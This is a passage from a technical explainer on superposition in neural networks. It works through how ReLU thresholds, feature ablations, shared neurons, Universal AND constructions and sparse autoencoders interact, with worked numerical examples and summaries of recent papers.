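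Because the features interact, the order of ablations matters. Deleting feature 2 raises output 1 by 0.6 if feature 1 is still present, but has no effect if feature 1 has already been deleted. The Shapley value from game theory averages over both orders. It assigns 0.7 to feature 1 and $-0.3$ to feature 2, which add up to the output of 0.4, but neither number is the effect of an actual ablation.

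Trained networks can also hide a feature below a threshold. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) trained autoencoders with a ReLU output on 16 independent features in four dimensions, each present on 10 percent of inputs. They gave two features, A and B, opposite directions, then held the encoder fixed and trained the output for B to stay at zero. Across 100 such models, the probability that the B output was higher for an input with B than for one without it, counting ties as half, fell to 0.505, which is close to chance.

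The feature was still present below the threshold. Restoring only the bias that B's output had before the silencing raised this probability to 0.815. The recovery was partial. At a false positive rate of about 1 percent, the restored output detected 36 percent of the inputs that contained B. It did worst when A was also present, with a mean squared error for B of 0.375, not much better than the 0.41 of an output that is always zero.

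A rising output doesn't by itself show that a hidden feature has come back. Samanta and colleagues also replaced the ReLU on B's output with an absolute value, which turns negative readouts into positive outputs. The outputs rose, but in all 100 models they were higher when only A was present than when only B was.

### Two features that look like a third

Number the features of the pentagon from 1 to 5 around the circle, and keep the squared length of 1.447 and the bias of $-0.447$, which make the code exact for a single feature at value 1. Features 1 and 3 are 144° apart, with feature 2 between them. Suppose that features 1 and 3 are both at value 1 and the rest are absent. The readout of feature 1 is then

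$$1.447 - 1.171 - 0.447 = -0.171 ,$$

and the readout of feature 3 is the same, so both outputs are zero. Feature 2 gets a contribution of 0.447 from each neighbour. The bias cancels only one of them, leaving an output of 0.447 for a feature that isn't there.

| Ablated | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.447 | 0 |
| Feature 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Feature 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
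| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The outputs of features 4 and 5 are zero throughout. All these numbers are calculations from the weights, not measurements on a trained network.

Deleting feature 3 restores feature 1 to its correct value and removes the false reading of feature 2. The interaction term is $-1$ on outputs 1 and 3, where the two contributions have opposite signs, and $+0.447$ on output 2, where they have the same sign. Ablating feature 2's coefficient changes nothing because the coefficient is already zero, even though feature 2 is the only feature with a nonzero output.

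The confusion arises because the directions of features 1 and 3 add up to 0.618 times the direction of feature 2, so the input produces the same activations as feature 2 alone at value 0.618. No decoder can tell these two inputs apart. As in the code with three features, the ReLU's output is closer to the input with fewer active features.

The pentagon that Chen and colleagues found in training has a squared length of 1.370 and a bias of $-0.282$. The same calculation gives outputs of 0 for features 1 and 3 and 0.565 for feature 2. Deleting feature 3 raises output 1 to 1.088 and lowers output 2 to 0.141. The false reading of feature 2 doesn't disappear, because the weaker bias lets some interference through even when only one feature is active.

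These results also depend on the feature values. In the pentagon with bias $-0.447$, suppose feature 1 is at 1, feature 3 is at 0.5, and feature 2 is absent. The output for feature 1 falls to 0.415, the output for feature 3 is 0, and the output for feature 2 is 0.224 despite its absence.

### Removing a value and removing a direction

Coefficient ablation subtracts $x_j w_j$ from the activations. Direction ablation instead removes everything that lies along the direction of feature $j$:

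$$h' = h - (\hat w_j \cdot h)\,\hat w_j ,$$

where $\hat w_j$ is $w_j$ scaled to length 1. The projection also removes whatever other features contribute along that direction, so it can affect an input on which feature $j$ is absent.

Suppose only feature 2 is active, at value 1, in the code with three directions at 120°. Coefficient ablation of feature 1 changes nothing, because feature 1 is absent. But projecting out the direction of feature 1 changes the activations from $w_2$ to $w_2 + \tfrac12 w_1$, and the readout of feature 2 falls from 1 to $1 - \tfrac14 = 0.75$. In general, if the cosine between two directions is $\rho$, projecting out one of them multiplies the other feature's signal by $1 - \rho^2$.

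The two kinds of ablation can have opposite effects. In the antipodal pair at $(1, 0.6)$, ablating feature 2's coefficient raises output 1 from 0.4 to 1. Ablating its direction lowers output 1 to 0, because both features lie on the same line and the projection removes them together.

A negative bias adds to the damage. Suppose that only feature 3 of the pentagon is active, at value 1, and we project out the direction of feature 1. This leaves 35 percent of feature 3's signal before the bias, or 0.5, and subtracting 0.447 for the bias leaves an output of 0.053. Feature 2's output rises from zero to 0.362, so ablating an inactive feature makes the input look mostly like feature 2.

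Samanta and colleagues measured this kind of damage in 30 of their trained antipodal models. Projecting out B's direction raised the mean squared error for A from 0.0203 to 0.0457. That is slightly worse than always outputting zero for A, which would give an error of about 0.041 for the feature values they used. LEACE, a method that removes linearly readable information about a concept while changing the activations as little as possible, raised the error to 0.0440. Silencing B at its own output left the error for A unchanged.

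A slanted projection can avoid some of this damage. If the directions of A and B aren't parallel, a linear map can remove B and leave A unchanged. But Samanta and colleagues show that such a map must stretch some vectors by a factor of at least $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, which grows without limit as the two directions approach the same line. For an antipodal pair, no such map exists. Protecting all the other features at once can also be impossible. In the 120° code, $w_2 = -(w_1 + w_3)$, so any linear map that preserves features 1 and 3 must also preserve feature 2. The same is true in any code where the unwanted feature's direction is a linear combination of the others.

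Coefficient ablation avoids these problems, but it requires knowing the feature's value, which the activations may not determine. In the antipodal pair, $h = 0.4$ could come from $(1, 0.6)$, $(0.7, 0.3)$ or $(0.4, 0)$. Deleting feature 2 should leave output 1 at 1, 0.7 or 0.4 respectively, so no operation on $h$ alone can give the correct output in all three cases. Researchers know the feature values in a toy model because they chose the input, but in a real network they have to estimate them, usually with a learned dictionary.

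### A bias fitted to features that are no longer there

A researcher may want to remove features permanently, for example to study only the few that matter for one task. Even a perfect coefficient ablation leaves the remaining readouts with biases that training fitted to interference from all the features.

This is easiest to see in a linear network. As Prieto and colleagues note, the best bias for a linear autoencoder depends on the features' average values $\mu_j$. For feature $i$ it is

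$$b_i = (1 - \|w_i\|^2)\,\mu_i - \sum_{j \neq i} G_{ij}\,\mu_j .$$

The bias in the readout of feature $i$ includes one term for each other feature, which cancels that feature's average interference. Deleting feature $j$ everywhere removes its interference but leaves its term in the bias, so the readout of feature $i$ is off by $-G_{ij}\mu_j$ on average. In a linear readout, replacing feature $j$ with its average value $\mu_j$ instead of zero avoids this error.

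In a ReLU network, replacing features with their averages isn't enough, because the bias also filters out interference that varies from input to input. In the earlier example of 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, twenty features are active at a time, the typical interference is 0.13 and the bias is $-0.26$. If we keep only a tenth of the features, about two are active at a time and the typical interference falls to 0.04. A bias of about $-0.085$ would now filter it just as strictly, but the old bias still lowers the readout of every active feature by 0.26.

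The same thing happens in the pentagon if only feature 1 remains. No interference is left to filter, but the output for a value of 0.5 is still 0.276, and the mean squared error is still 0.032. Setting the bias to zero raises the error to 0.067, because the feature's direction is too long and the output becomes $1.447x$. We have to change the bias and the length together to make the readout exact.

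*Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) describes a trained network that computes the ReLU of each of 100 features, which share neurons and are each active with probability 0.02. When the researchers activated one feature and set the other 99 to zero, its output rose with an average slope of about 0.81 instead of 1, and the slope was almost the same for every feature. Shrinking the outputs limits false readings on the many features that are usually absent. In this test, the output stayed too low even though no other feature was active to interfere with it.

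### Three kinds of independence

Two features can be independent in three senses. They are statistically independent if knowing one gives no information about the other, which is a property of the data. They are geometrically orthogonal if their directions are perpendicular, which is a property of the weights. They are causally separable on a set of inputs if deleting either leaves the other's output unchanged, and the effect of deleting both is the sum of the separate effects on every output. Causal separability depends on the data, the weights and the nonlinearity.

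None of these follows from another:

| Two features in a ReLU code | Statistically independent | Orthogonal | Causally separable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, in an antipodal pair | Yes | No | No |
| Mutually exclusive, in an antipodal pair | No | No | Yes, on inputs that occur |
| Always together, each with its own dimension | No | Yes | Yes |
| Independent and perpendicular, with a third feature halfway between | Yes | Yes | No |

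In the last row, the coupling appears in the third feature's output. Suppose all three directions have length 1 and the third feature is absent. Each of the other two features, when at value 1, contributes 0.71 to the third feature's readout, and a bias of $-0.71$ filters out either contribution alone. Together they produce a false reading of 0.71, which disappears if we delete either one. We would miss this coupling if we checked only whether the two features overlap with each other.

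Elhage and colleagues call a representation decomposable if it splits into features whose meaning doesn't depend on the values of other features. The toy model's activation vector meets this condition because each feature adds its own term to the sum. The outputs don't, because the same value of feature 1 can give different outputs depending on feature 2. A correct decomposition of the activations can therefore fail to separate the features' effects on the outputs.

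*Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) reports such coupling in toy networks that compute the absolute values of six independent features. When the features shared too few hidden dimensions, they excited and inhibited the computation of unrelated features. A network with enough hidden dimensions can compute all six without these effects.

Statistical independence can even cause a network to weaken a feature. Samanta and colleagues took models in which they had silenced the output for B, let the encoder change again, and trained with a loss that included only the outputs of the other 15 features. Training still shrank the length of B's encoder direction from 0.2 to 0.0025. In a control run with B set to zero on every input, the length stayed at exactly 0.2, so the shrinking came from B's effect on the other outputs.

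B could only add error there, because it carried no information about the other features. If $v$ is B's direction and $\sigma_B^2$ its variance, Samanta and colleagues show that B adds

$$\frac{\sigma_B^2}{n}\, v^\top H v$$

to the loss on the other outputs, where $n$ is the number of features and the matrix $H$ measures how strongly those outputs respond to each direction. Directions that affect the outputs raise the loss, so training shrinks them. The formula assumes that B doesn't change which ReLUs are active, which isn't always true in the trained models. The comparison with the control run doesn't need this assumption.

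### How often features interfere with each other

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of interference. In alternating interference, one feature is present and the other is absent, and the network has to avoid a false reading of the absent one. In simultaneous interference, both are present, and the network has to detect both without confusing them with one feature at a different strength. A threshold handles alternating interference easily, because it only has to separate high readouts from low ones. Simultaneous interference is harder, because the readout of a present feature should be the same whether or not the other is there, yet still differ from the readout when the feature is absent.

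Hidden features and interaction terms occur only when two or more features are active at once, which is called simultaneous interference. If only one feature is active, deleting it can remove its own reading and any false readings it causes, but there is no other feature to uncover. This case is called alternating interference. For two independent features that are each present with probability $p$, alternating interference occurs with probability $2p(1-p)$, or about $2p$ when $p$ is small, and simultaneous interference occurs with probability $p^2$.

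The strongest defence of ablating features one at a time is the argument by Gurnee and colleagues that simultaneous interference is a "non-issue" for features that are sufficiently rare and uncorrelated. In an antipodal pair with uniformly distributed values, the average size of the interaction term is $p^2/3$. At $p = 0.05$, that is less than 0.001, so it would be barely detectable in a study that averages over ordinary inputs.

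Training can make the problem even rarer by separating features that often occur together, as in the earlier toy models. Gurnee and colleagues point out that some features, such as those for exact word sequences, never occur together. The text at any position can contain "social security" or "prime factors" but not both, so a network can superpose the features for these phrases without simultaneous interference.

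Samanta and colleagues found a similar pattern in 1,200 training runs with a learned encoder. Features A and B ended up pointing in nearly opposite directions in 5 percent of runs when they occurred independently, and in 48 percent when the researchers suppressed their co-occurrence as strongly as possible. The suppression also changed how often each feature occurred, so co-occurrence may not explain the whole difference.

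The defence is weaker for a study of one particular feature, because such a study uses inputs that contain it. When one feature of an antipodal pair is present, the probability that its partner is also present is $p$, not $p^2$. A network also has many pairs, which gives coupling more chances to occur. The table shows how often coupling occurs as features become more frequent, for 80 independent features stored as 40 antipodal pairs.

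| Each feature present on | A given pair is active together | Partner present, given one feature | At least one of 40 pairs active together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs | 0.01% | 1% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 5% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 1% | 10% | 33% |
| 20% | 4% | 20% | 80% |

In a pentagon, each feature overlaps with the four others. If each feature is present on 5 percent of inputs, at least one of those four is present on 19 percent of the inputs that contain a given feature.

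In a large code, any given pair of features is rarely active together, but nearly every input activates some pairs. With 10,000 independent features and an average of twenty active, a given pair is active together on only one input in 250,000, but an average input contains about 200 active pairs. Most of the resulting effects are small because a typical overlap is 0.03. Deleting one feature at value 1 shifts the reading of another by about that much, and deleting ten such features at once shifts it by about 0.1 if the overlaps have random signs. Such a shift can change whether a feature registers when its readout is close to the threshold.

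A wider layer can limit this effect on every input, but the required width is large. Shi and colleagues explain that if at most $k$ features are active, with values up to 1, and no overlap exceeds $\mu$, the total interference in any readout is at most $k\mu$. To keep it below 0.1 with twenty active features, the overlaps must stay below 0.005. For 10,000 features of length 1, the overlap bound then requires about 8,000 dimensions, only a fifth fewer than one per feature. Shi and colleagues also report a more general result by Garg and colleagues: any single linear readout that works for all combinations of $k$ features needs a layer whose width grows almost with the square of $k$.

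Superposition therefore saves the most space when a network has to be accurate only on average. The definitions in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) require an ordinary linear representation to have a small error on each feature for every input, but they require only a small expected error for a ReLU readout like the one in the toy model. The antipodal pair does well on average at $p = 0.05$, yet it outputs zero for both features whenever they occur together at full strength. The average error doesn't show what the network does on those inputs.

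*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) notes that adversarial inputs can activate combinations of features that natural data never produces. Researchers who write test inputs with several unusual properties at once may do the same by accident.

The assumption that features are uncorrelated is a bigger problem, because related features in real text occur together far more often than they would by chance. If each feature of an antipodal pair is present on 5 percent of inputs, and half the inputs with one also contain the other, both are present on 2.5 percent of inputs, ten times as often as if they were independent. Training may avoid giving such a pair opposite directions, but the arrangement it uses instead can make their readings depend on each other even more.

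In the word network of Prieto and colleagues, for example, related words help push the readout of "Beatles" above its threshold. Deleting them can drop the readout back below the threshold, which removes a correct reading. The related words help in most passages that contain "Beatles", so this isn't rare.

Ablating one feature can change the reading of another even when both are rare. In the earlier example of two features that are always equal and share one dimension, deleting one halves the other's reading on every input that contains them. The deletion also creates an input that never occurred in training, where one feature is present without the other.

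## Hidden neurons that compute and suppress interference at once

In the toy models so far, the ReLU comes last and only suppresses interference in the readouts. Neurons inside a real network also combine features into new ones, which requires a nonlinearity too. When features share such a neuron, a single ReLU has to both compute the new features and suppress the interference.

### The absolute-value network

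Elhage and colleagues first added a ReLU to the hidden layer of their reconstruction model, but training found a way around it. If the hidden neurons had biases, these became positive, which kept the neurons in the range where a ReLU changes nothing. The researchers therefore switched to a task that needs a nonlinearity, which is to output the absolute value of every feature. Two ReLUs are enough for one feature:

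$$|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) .$$

The network computes $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x)$ and then $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_2 h + b)$. A feature that is present takes a value between $-1$ and 1. With three features and six neurons, training produced the obvious solution of one neuron for the positive side of each feature and one for the negative side.

The next network had 100 features and 40 neurons, enough for only 20 features without sharing. When each feature was present on 30 percent of inputs or more, every neuron served one feature. At 10 percent a few neurons began to mix features, at 3 percent a small number of neurons carried many features each, and at 0.1 percent all the neurons did. The mixing began among the least important features. Each feature was 0.8 times as important as the one before, so the twenty-first was only about 1 percent as important as the first, and the features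 that shared neurons at moderate sparsity barely affected the loss.

Many mixed neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. Nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations would come from the feature with the large weight, so a researcher who looked only at those activations would miss the other features.

### A shared neuron and its inhibitor

Elhage and colleagues worked out how one of these networks shared its neurons. In the pattern they found, one neuron reads two features with the weights $[2, -\tfrac12]$ and feeds their two outputs with the weights $[\tfrac12, 2]$. It computes

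$$s = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - \tfrac12 x_2) ,$$

so it handles the positive side of feature 1 and the negative side of feature 2. Multiplying the weights along each path gives the right answer for both, since $2 \cdot \tfrac12 = 1$ and $\tfrac12 \cdot 2 = 1$. The cross terms are very unequal. Feature 1 at value 1 adds $2 \cdot 2 = 4$ to output 2, whereas feature 2 at value $-1$ adds only $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac14$ to output 1.

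A second neuron suppresses the large false reading. It fires when feature 1 is positive, and its weight to output 2 is strongly negative. Suppose it computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and its weight is $-5$. Output 2 then receives $4 - 5 = -1$, which the output ReLU turns into zero. The inhibition doesn't have to match the interference exactly, because the output ReLU removes any excess.

| $x_1$, $x_2$ | Shared neuron | Output 1 | Output 2 without inhibitor | Output 2 with inhibitor | Correct outputs |
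|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 and 0 |
| 0, −1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0 and 1 |
| 1, −1 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 5 | 0 | 1 and 1 |

The unequal weights put nearly all the interference on one output, where one inhibitor can remove it. With input weights of $[1, -1]$ and output weights of $[1, 1]$, each feature would cause a false reading of 1 on the other, and removing both would take two inhibitors. In this small example, sharing saves one neuron but the inhibitor requires another, so the network gains only if the inhibitor also does other work.

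The last row of the table shows a drawback of the inhibition, which hides feature 2 when both features are present. Deleting feature 1 makes feature 2 reappear at its correct value of 1. Feature 2 also disappears when feature 1 is $-1$, this time because the shared neuron receives $-2 + \tfrac12 = -1.5$ and shuts off. So either sign of feature 1 can hide feature 2, although the two features are independent in the data.

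### Inhibition that looks like "not"

In the absolute-value network, the inhibition only corrects interference caused by sharing neurons, and the task contains no relation between the two features. Someone who saw only these weights might still conclude that output 2 represents "feature 2 and not feature 1", because networks also use this arrangement of excitation and inhibition to compute such relations when they need them. *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* gives the example of an image feature for bananas that must not respond to duck bills. Parts of a duck bill may excite the banana feature, and negative weights from other features can then cancel this excitation.

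The researchers looked for images that excite and inhibit a feature at the same time, which they call maximally tense. To find them, they multiplied each activation in an earlier layer by the gradient of the feature with respect to that activation, then summed the positive and negative products separately. An image is tense if both sums are large in magnitude.

They tested the method on the six-feature absolute-value networks from the previous section, where a shortage of hidden neurons created tension on unrelated outputs. They also tested it on networks that computed XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is on. XOR itself requires inhibition, because the network has to cancel the response when both inputs are on. As expected, the wide XOR network showed tension on those inputs. The narrow ones showed it both there and on unrelated outputs, so tension alone isn't enough to distinguish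 inhibition that the task requires from inhibition that suppresses interference.

In a toy network, researchers can separate the two because they know which inputs each output should depend on. For the image classifier InceptionV1, the study used an indirect test. If tension comes from features that interfere with many others, the same images should be tense for many units. The researchers picked the most tense images for each of 20 random units per layer, then measured the share of distinct images among all the picks. This share fell sharply in the deeper layers, while the images that activated the units most strongly were still almost all different from unit to unit.

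The result is consistent with noise suppression, but images with many objects might also excite and inhibit many units for other reasons. The test describes a whole layer and can't classify any particular negative weight. The study concludes that explaining inhibition in deep layers cleanly will probably require separating the superposed features first. Researchers have since taken up the question in language models, where they try to identify interference weights, the part of a connection that exists only because features share dimensions.

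### Computing every AND with shared neurons

The absolute-value network computes one function per feature. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* instead describes a layer that computes the AND of every pair of $n$ binary features, a task known as Universal AND. If pairs don't share neurons, each pair needs its own neuron, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, which outputs 1 only if both features are present. With 1,000 features, the layer would need 499,500 neurons.

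The shared version connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, with weights of 1 and a bias of $-1$. A neuron therefore outputs the number of present features in its subset, minus one, or zero if none are present. We read the AND of two features by averaging the outputs of all neurons connected to both.

Suppose there are 10,000 neurons and each connects to each feature with probability 0.05. A neuron then reads about 50 features, and any two features have about 25 neurons in common. If four features are present, the readouts for a pair are, on average:

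| Features of the pair that are present | Output of each common neuron | Average readout |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1, plus 1 for each other present feature it reads | 1.10 |
| One | 1 for each other present feature it reads | 0.15 |
| Neither | Nonzero only if it reads at least two present features | 0.01 |

The bias of $-1$ turns a sum into an AND and also filters out a lone feature from another pair. The filter is weakest in the middle row, where one feature of the pair already cancels the bias, so any other present feature that the neuron reads gets through in full.

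In the paper's construction, the probability of a connection is about $1/\sqrt d$ for $d$ neurons, up to logarithmic factors. The false reading in the middle row is proportional to this probability, so for a fixed number of present features the error also shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$. The number of features affects both only through the logarithmic factors, which ensure that every pair of features shares enough neurons. This construction assumes that each input feature has its own dimension. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, the layer must first read them out, and the theorem for this case needs about $\sqrt n$ neurons. The paper's abstract states a weaker bound of $n^{2/3}$.

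The paper proves that a linear readout can recover each pairwise AND even from an untrained layer with random weights and no biases, if the layer is wide enough. As Shi and colleagues point out, a successful readout of an AND is therefore no evidence that the network uses it.

### Why deep circuits need error correction

Each readout from such a layer has a small error. If the next layer computes ANDs of these ANDs, every neuron in it adds up the errors of all the features it reads, and the total error can grow exponentially over many layers.

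*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* prevents this by inserting a correction layer after each computing layer. The correction layer relies on the features being exactly 0 or 1. Its basic component consists of two ReLUs:

$$r(x) = 3\,\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac13) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac23)\bigr) .$$

This function is 0 for any $x$ below $\tfrac13$ and 1 for any $x$ above $\tfrac23$, so 0.2 becomes 0 and 0.85 becomes 1. A single ReLU removes small errors only on absent features, because it passes positive values unchanged. The second ReLU makes the function flat at the top, which removes small errors on present features too. The method would destroy a feature whose values between 0 and 1 carry information.

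Rounding every feature separately would take as many neurons as there are features, so the correction has to happen in superposition too. Each feature adds $+1$ or $-1$ to a small random set of neurons, and every neuron then rounds its total to the nearest whole number between $-2$ and 2. If few features are present, a neuron's total should be a whole number plus the combined errors of all the features connected to it. With $k$ features present, each neuron has connections from about $n/\sqrt{dk}$ features. Errors of size $\varepsilon$ with random signs therefore add up to about

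$$\varepsilon \sqrt{\frac{n}{\sqrt{dk}}} ,$$

which has to stay below $\tfrac13$ for the rounding to work. An AND layer produces errors of about $1/\sqrt d$. Inserting this for a fixed $k$ shows that $n$ can be at most about $d^{3/2}$, up to logarithmic factors. A deep network built in this way thus needs a width of about $n^{2/3}$, and twice as many layers as the circuit it computes. The rounding can also fail when several present features write to the same neuron, but this affects only a few of the neurons that each readout averages over.

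Shi and colleagues note that the argument for deep circuits is a proof sketch with draft supporting material. There is also little evidence that trained networks correct errors like this. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* cites an experiment by Heimersheim and Mendel as weak evidence for error correction. They found that small changes to an activation vector in GPT-2 small, an early language model, hardly changed the output.

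Adler and Shavit (2024), as summarised by Shi and colleagues, prevent errors from building up by thresholding after each stage. This recovers the exact 0 or 1 values, which the network then encodes again for the next stage. No error is passed on, whereas the correction layers above only reduce it to a tolerable size. To save neurons, Adler and Shavit treat features differently depending on how many outputs they influence. A feature that influences few outputs writes into channels that belong to those outputs, while features that influence many outputs share a common code. Their bound on the width is for the whole construction, so it doesn't show how many neurons the exact thresholding needs by itself.

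### How much room a threshold needs

Thresholding can recover exact values only if the interference is smaller than the margin, which is the distance between the clean readout and the threshold. Li, Jiang and colleagues calculate how many dimensions this takes in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (2026). They give $n$ features random directions in $d$ dimensions, with $k$ features present. Each present feature adds interference of about $1/\sqrt d$ to the readout of any other, and because the signs are random, the $k$ contributions add up to about $\sqrt{k/d}$.

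To compute the AND of two features, a neuron adds their readouts and checks whether the sum exceeds a threshold $\theta$. Without interference, the sum is 0, 1 or 2, depending on how many of the two are present. The margins, or distances from these sums to the threshold, are $\theta$, $\theta - 1$ and $2 - \theta$, so with $\theta = 1.5$ the smallest margin is 0.5.

In the earlier example of 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, with 20 present, random directions give a typical interference of about 0.2 in the sum of two readouts. The margin is 2.5 times this interference. That would be adequate for a single AND, but 199,600 pairs contain exactly one present feature, and more than a thousand of these would give a false "both present".

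Raising the threshold helps because it reduces the margin for the 190 pairs in which both features are present and increases it for the much larger group in which only one is. The table shows the number of dimensions that Li and colleagues' formulas give for this example. The formulas are exact only in the limit of very large networks.

| Requirement | $\theta = 1.5$ | Best $\theta$ |
|---|---|---|
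| Expected number of wrong ANDs close to zero | 3,900 | 2,800 |
| No wrong AND, with high probability | 3,600 | 2,700 |

The two requirements differ because the ANDs share readouts. If the readout of one absent feature is unusually high, its ANDs with all 20 present features can go wrong together. Such rare events raise the expected number of errors more than they raise the probability of having any. The gap is larger when $k$ is much smaller than $n$. The four widths then approach $16$, $4$, $8$ and $2$ times $k \log n$, reading the table row by row.

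These widths apply only to the stored vector. Each AND still has its own neuron, and there are almost 50 million pairs. The Universal AND construction instead reduces the number of neurons.

### The dispute over a trained example

All these constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Researchers disagree about whether it did in one small network. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 hidden neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 features. Its loss was lower than if it had computed 50 of the functions perfectly and ignored the rest. They took this as a sign that it computed more functions than it had neurons.

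Bhagat and colleagues (2025) disagreed, in a paper titled *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*. The original network had a residual connection, which adds the input directly to the output, and it embedded the features in random directions that overlapped slightly. Together, as Shi and colleagues explain, these made the task equivalent to fitting

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx ,$$

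where the matrix $M$ mixes each feature into the outputs of others. When Bhagat and colleagues set $M$ to zero, the advantage disappeared, even if they started from a network trained with the mixing. The neurons' weights also lined up with the main directions of $M$. The network had apparently lowered its loss by fitting the linear mixture. The curves come from single training runs, and the complete mechanism remains unresolved, but the experiment with $M = 0$ is strong evidence against the original interpretation.

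In July 2026, *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* revisited the problem without the residual connection, so $M$ was zero from the start. The network again computed only half of the 100 functions when trained on the usual squared error, but it computed all of them about equally well when trained on the fourth power of the error.

The exponent determines how heavily the loss penalizes one large error compared with many small ones. An error of 1 adds as much to the loss as 100 errors of 0.1 under squared error, and as much as 10,000 of them under the fourth power. The higher exponent therefore puts a much larger relative penalty on ignoring a feature completely. All the exponents the researchers tried from 2.5 to 8 had the same effect.

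The trained network resembles the Universal AND construction. Each feature activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 of these sets. To test whether the sets identify the features, the researchers took the activations that one feature produced and placed them on another feature's neurons. In every pair they tested, the second feature then had the largest output. A simplified version of the network, with three adjustable numbers besides the list of which neurons each feature uses, had 1.13 times the trained network's loss, compared with 28 times for ignoring half the features.

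This is good evidence that a trained network can compute in superposition, at least with a single hidden layer and a loss function that few real networks use. Which neurons are in each set seems to matter little, since random sets with small overlaps worked almost as well as the trained ones. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, found the same effect of the loss in 400 small networks of several widths. Under the best linear readout, networks trained with squared error had 19 to 32 times the theoretical minimum interference, while those trained with the fourth power of the error were within 0.1 percent of the minimum. But random directions also reach the minimum, so being close to it doesn't show that training found a special arrangement.

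The July 2026 network also contains inhibition that has no logical meaning. Its hidden neurons have no biases. Instead, each feature has a weight of about 0.34 to the neurons in its own set and about $-0.02$ to the remaining 45 or so. Reading these small negative weights as logical relations would put a "not" between every feature and most of the network.

### Lowering every response

This network also limits interference without a threshold, by lowering all its outputs, which gives the slope of about 0.81 mentioned in the previous section. A simplified calculation shows why the network stops near 0.8. Suppose one feature is present at value 1, all outputs are scaled by a factor $c$, and before scaling each of the 99 other outputs has a leak of size $g$. The loss is

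$$(1-c)^4 + 99\,(cg)^4 .$$

Lowering $c$ slightly below 1 adds almost nothing to the loss, because the fourth power of a small shortfall is tiny, and it reduces all 99 leaks. The best value is $c = 1/(1 + (99g^4)^{1/3})$, which equals 0.81 when $g$ is about 0.11. Leaks of about a tenth of the signal could therefore explain the observed slope.

A threshold removes small readings and keeps large ones, whereas scaling leaves the ratio between interference and signal unchanged. Borobia and colleagues illustrate this with the three directions at 120°, where the overlap between any two is $\tfrac12$ in size. If we multiply the readouts by $\tfrac1{10}$, $\tfrac1{20}$ and $\tfrac1{20}$, the largest interference falls to $\tfrac1{20}$. Scaling each readout back up to its full response to its own feature returns the largest interference to $\tfrac12$. Lower responses improve the loss, which measures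 absolute errors, but they don't make the features easier for a later layer to tell apart.

### One threshold for many circuits

In the Universal AND example, a neuron that reads 50 features helps compute 1,225 ANDs, with the same bias of $-1$ for each. Suppose it reads features $a$, $b$ and $c$, and only $a$ and $c$ are present. The neuron outputs 1, which is correct for the readout of "$a$ and $c$" but adds 0.04 of interference to the readout of "$a$ and $b$" after averaging over 25 neurons. Deleting either $a$ or $c$ turns the neuron off. An ablation at this neuron therefore can't distinguish an AND that the network computes from an accidental interaction between two features, because the difference lies in the weights that read from the neuron.

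There is no correct way to divide the bias among the ANDs either. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are all present, three separate AND neurons would output 1 each, for a total of 3. The shared neuron outputs 2, because it subtracts its bias once from the whole sum. A circuit diagram that gives every AND its own copy of the bias therefore gives the wrong total. If the diagram instead assigns the bias to one AND, the other two have no threshold, and each would respond to a single feature. The threshold applies to the sum of everything that reaches the neuron on a given input, so it can't be part of any one feature's circuit alone.

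## What sparse dictionaries recover from features that share directions

Most of the ablations so far used feature values we chose ourselves. In a language model, researchers have to estimate both the features and their values, usually with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which learns a dictionary of directions, or atoms. Like the network, an SAE filters with thresholds, so ablating an atom involves two filters that were trained for different purposes.

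### How an SAE encodes and decodes

For an activation vector $h$, an SAE computes a list of coefficients $f$ and a reconstruction $\hat h$:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(E(h - c) + \beta\bigr), \qquad \hat h = Df + c .$$

The columns of $D$ are the atoms. Each row of the encoder matrix $E$ projects the activations onto one direction, $\beta$ sets the thresholds, and $c$ is a constant offset. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the coefficients.

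The sparsity penalty is needed because a dictionary can reconstruct activations well without finding the network's features. For example, a dictionary with two atoms in opposite directions along each axis can reconstruct every activation vector in $m$ dimensions exactly, whatever the features are, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(t) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-t) = t$. But about $m$ of these $2m$ atoms are active on each input. The penalty favours dictionaries that use fewer active atoms, and the hope is that, if the true features are sparse, those atoms lie close to the feature directions.

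The penalty also pushes every coefficient towards zero, including the correct ones. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measured this on a toy network by keeping each input's set of active atoms and refitting only their coefficients. The coefficients rose by 22.5 percent on average, and the reconstruction error fell by 91 percent. TopK SAEs avoid this bias by dropping the penalty and instead keeping the $k$ largest projections and setting the rest to zero. The same refit left their average coefficient unchanged.

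### Two filters fitted to different targets

As Shi and colleagues point out, a ReLU encoder belongs to the same class of decoders as the toy model's output, because both apply a threshold to a weighted sum. But the toy model's thresholds reduce errors in the feature values, while an SAE's reduce errors in the activations. The SAE is also trained without any information about where a later layer's thresholds lie.

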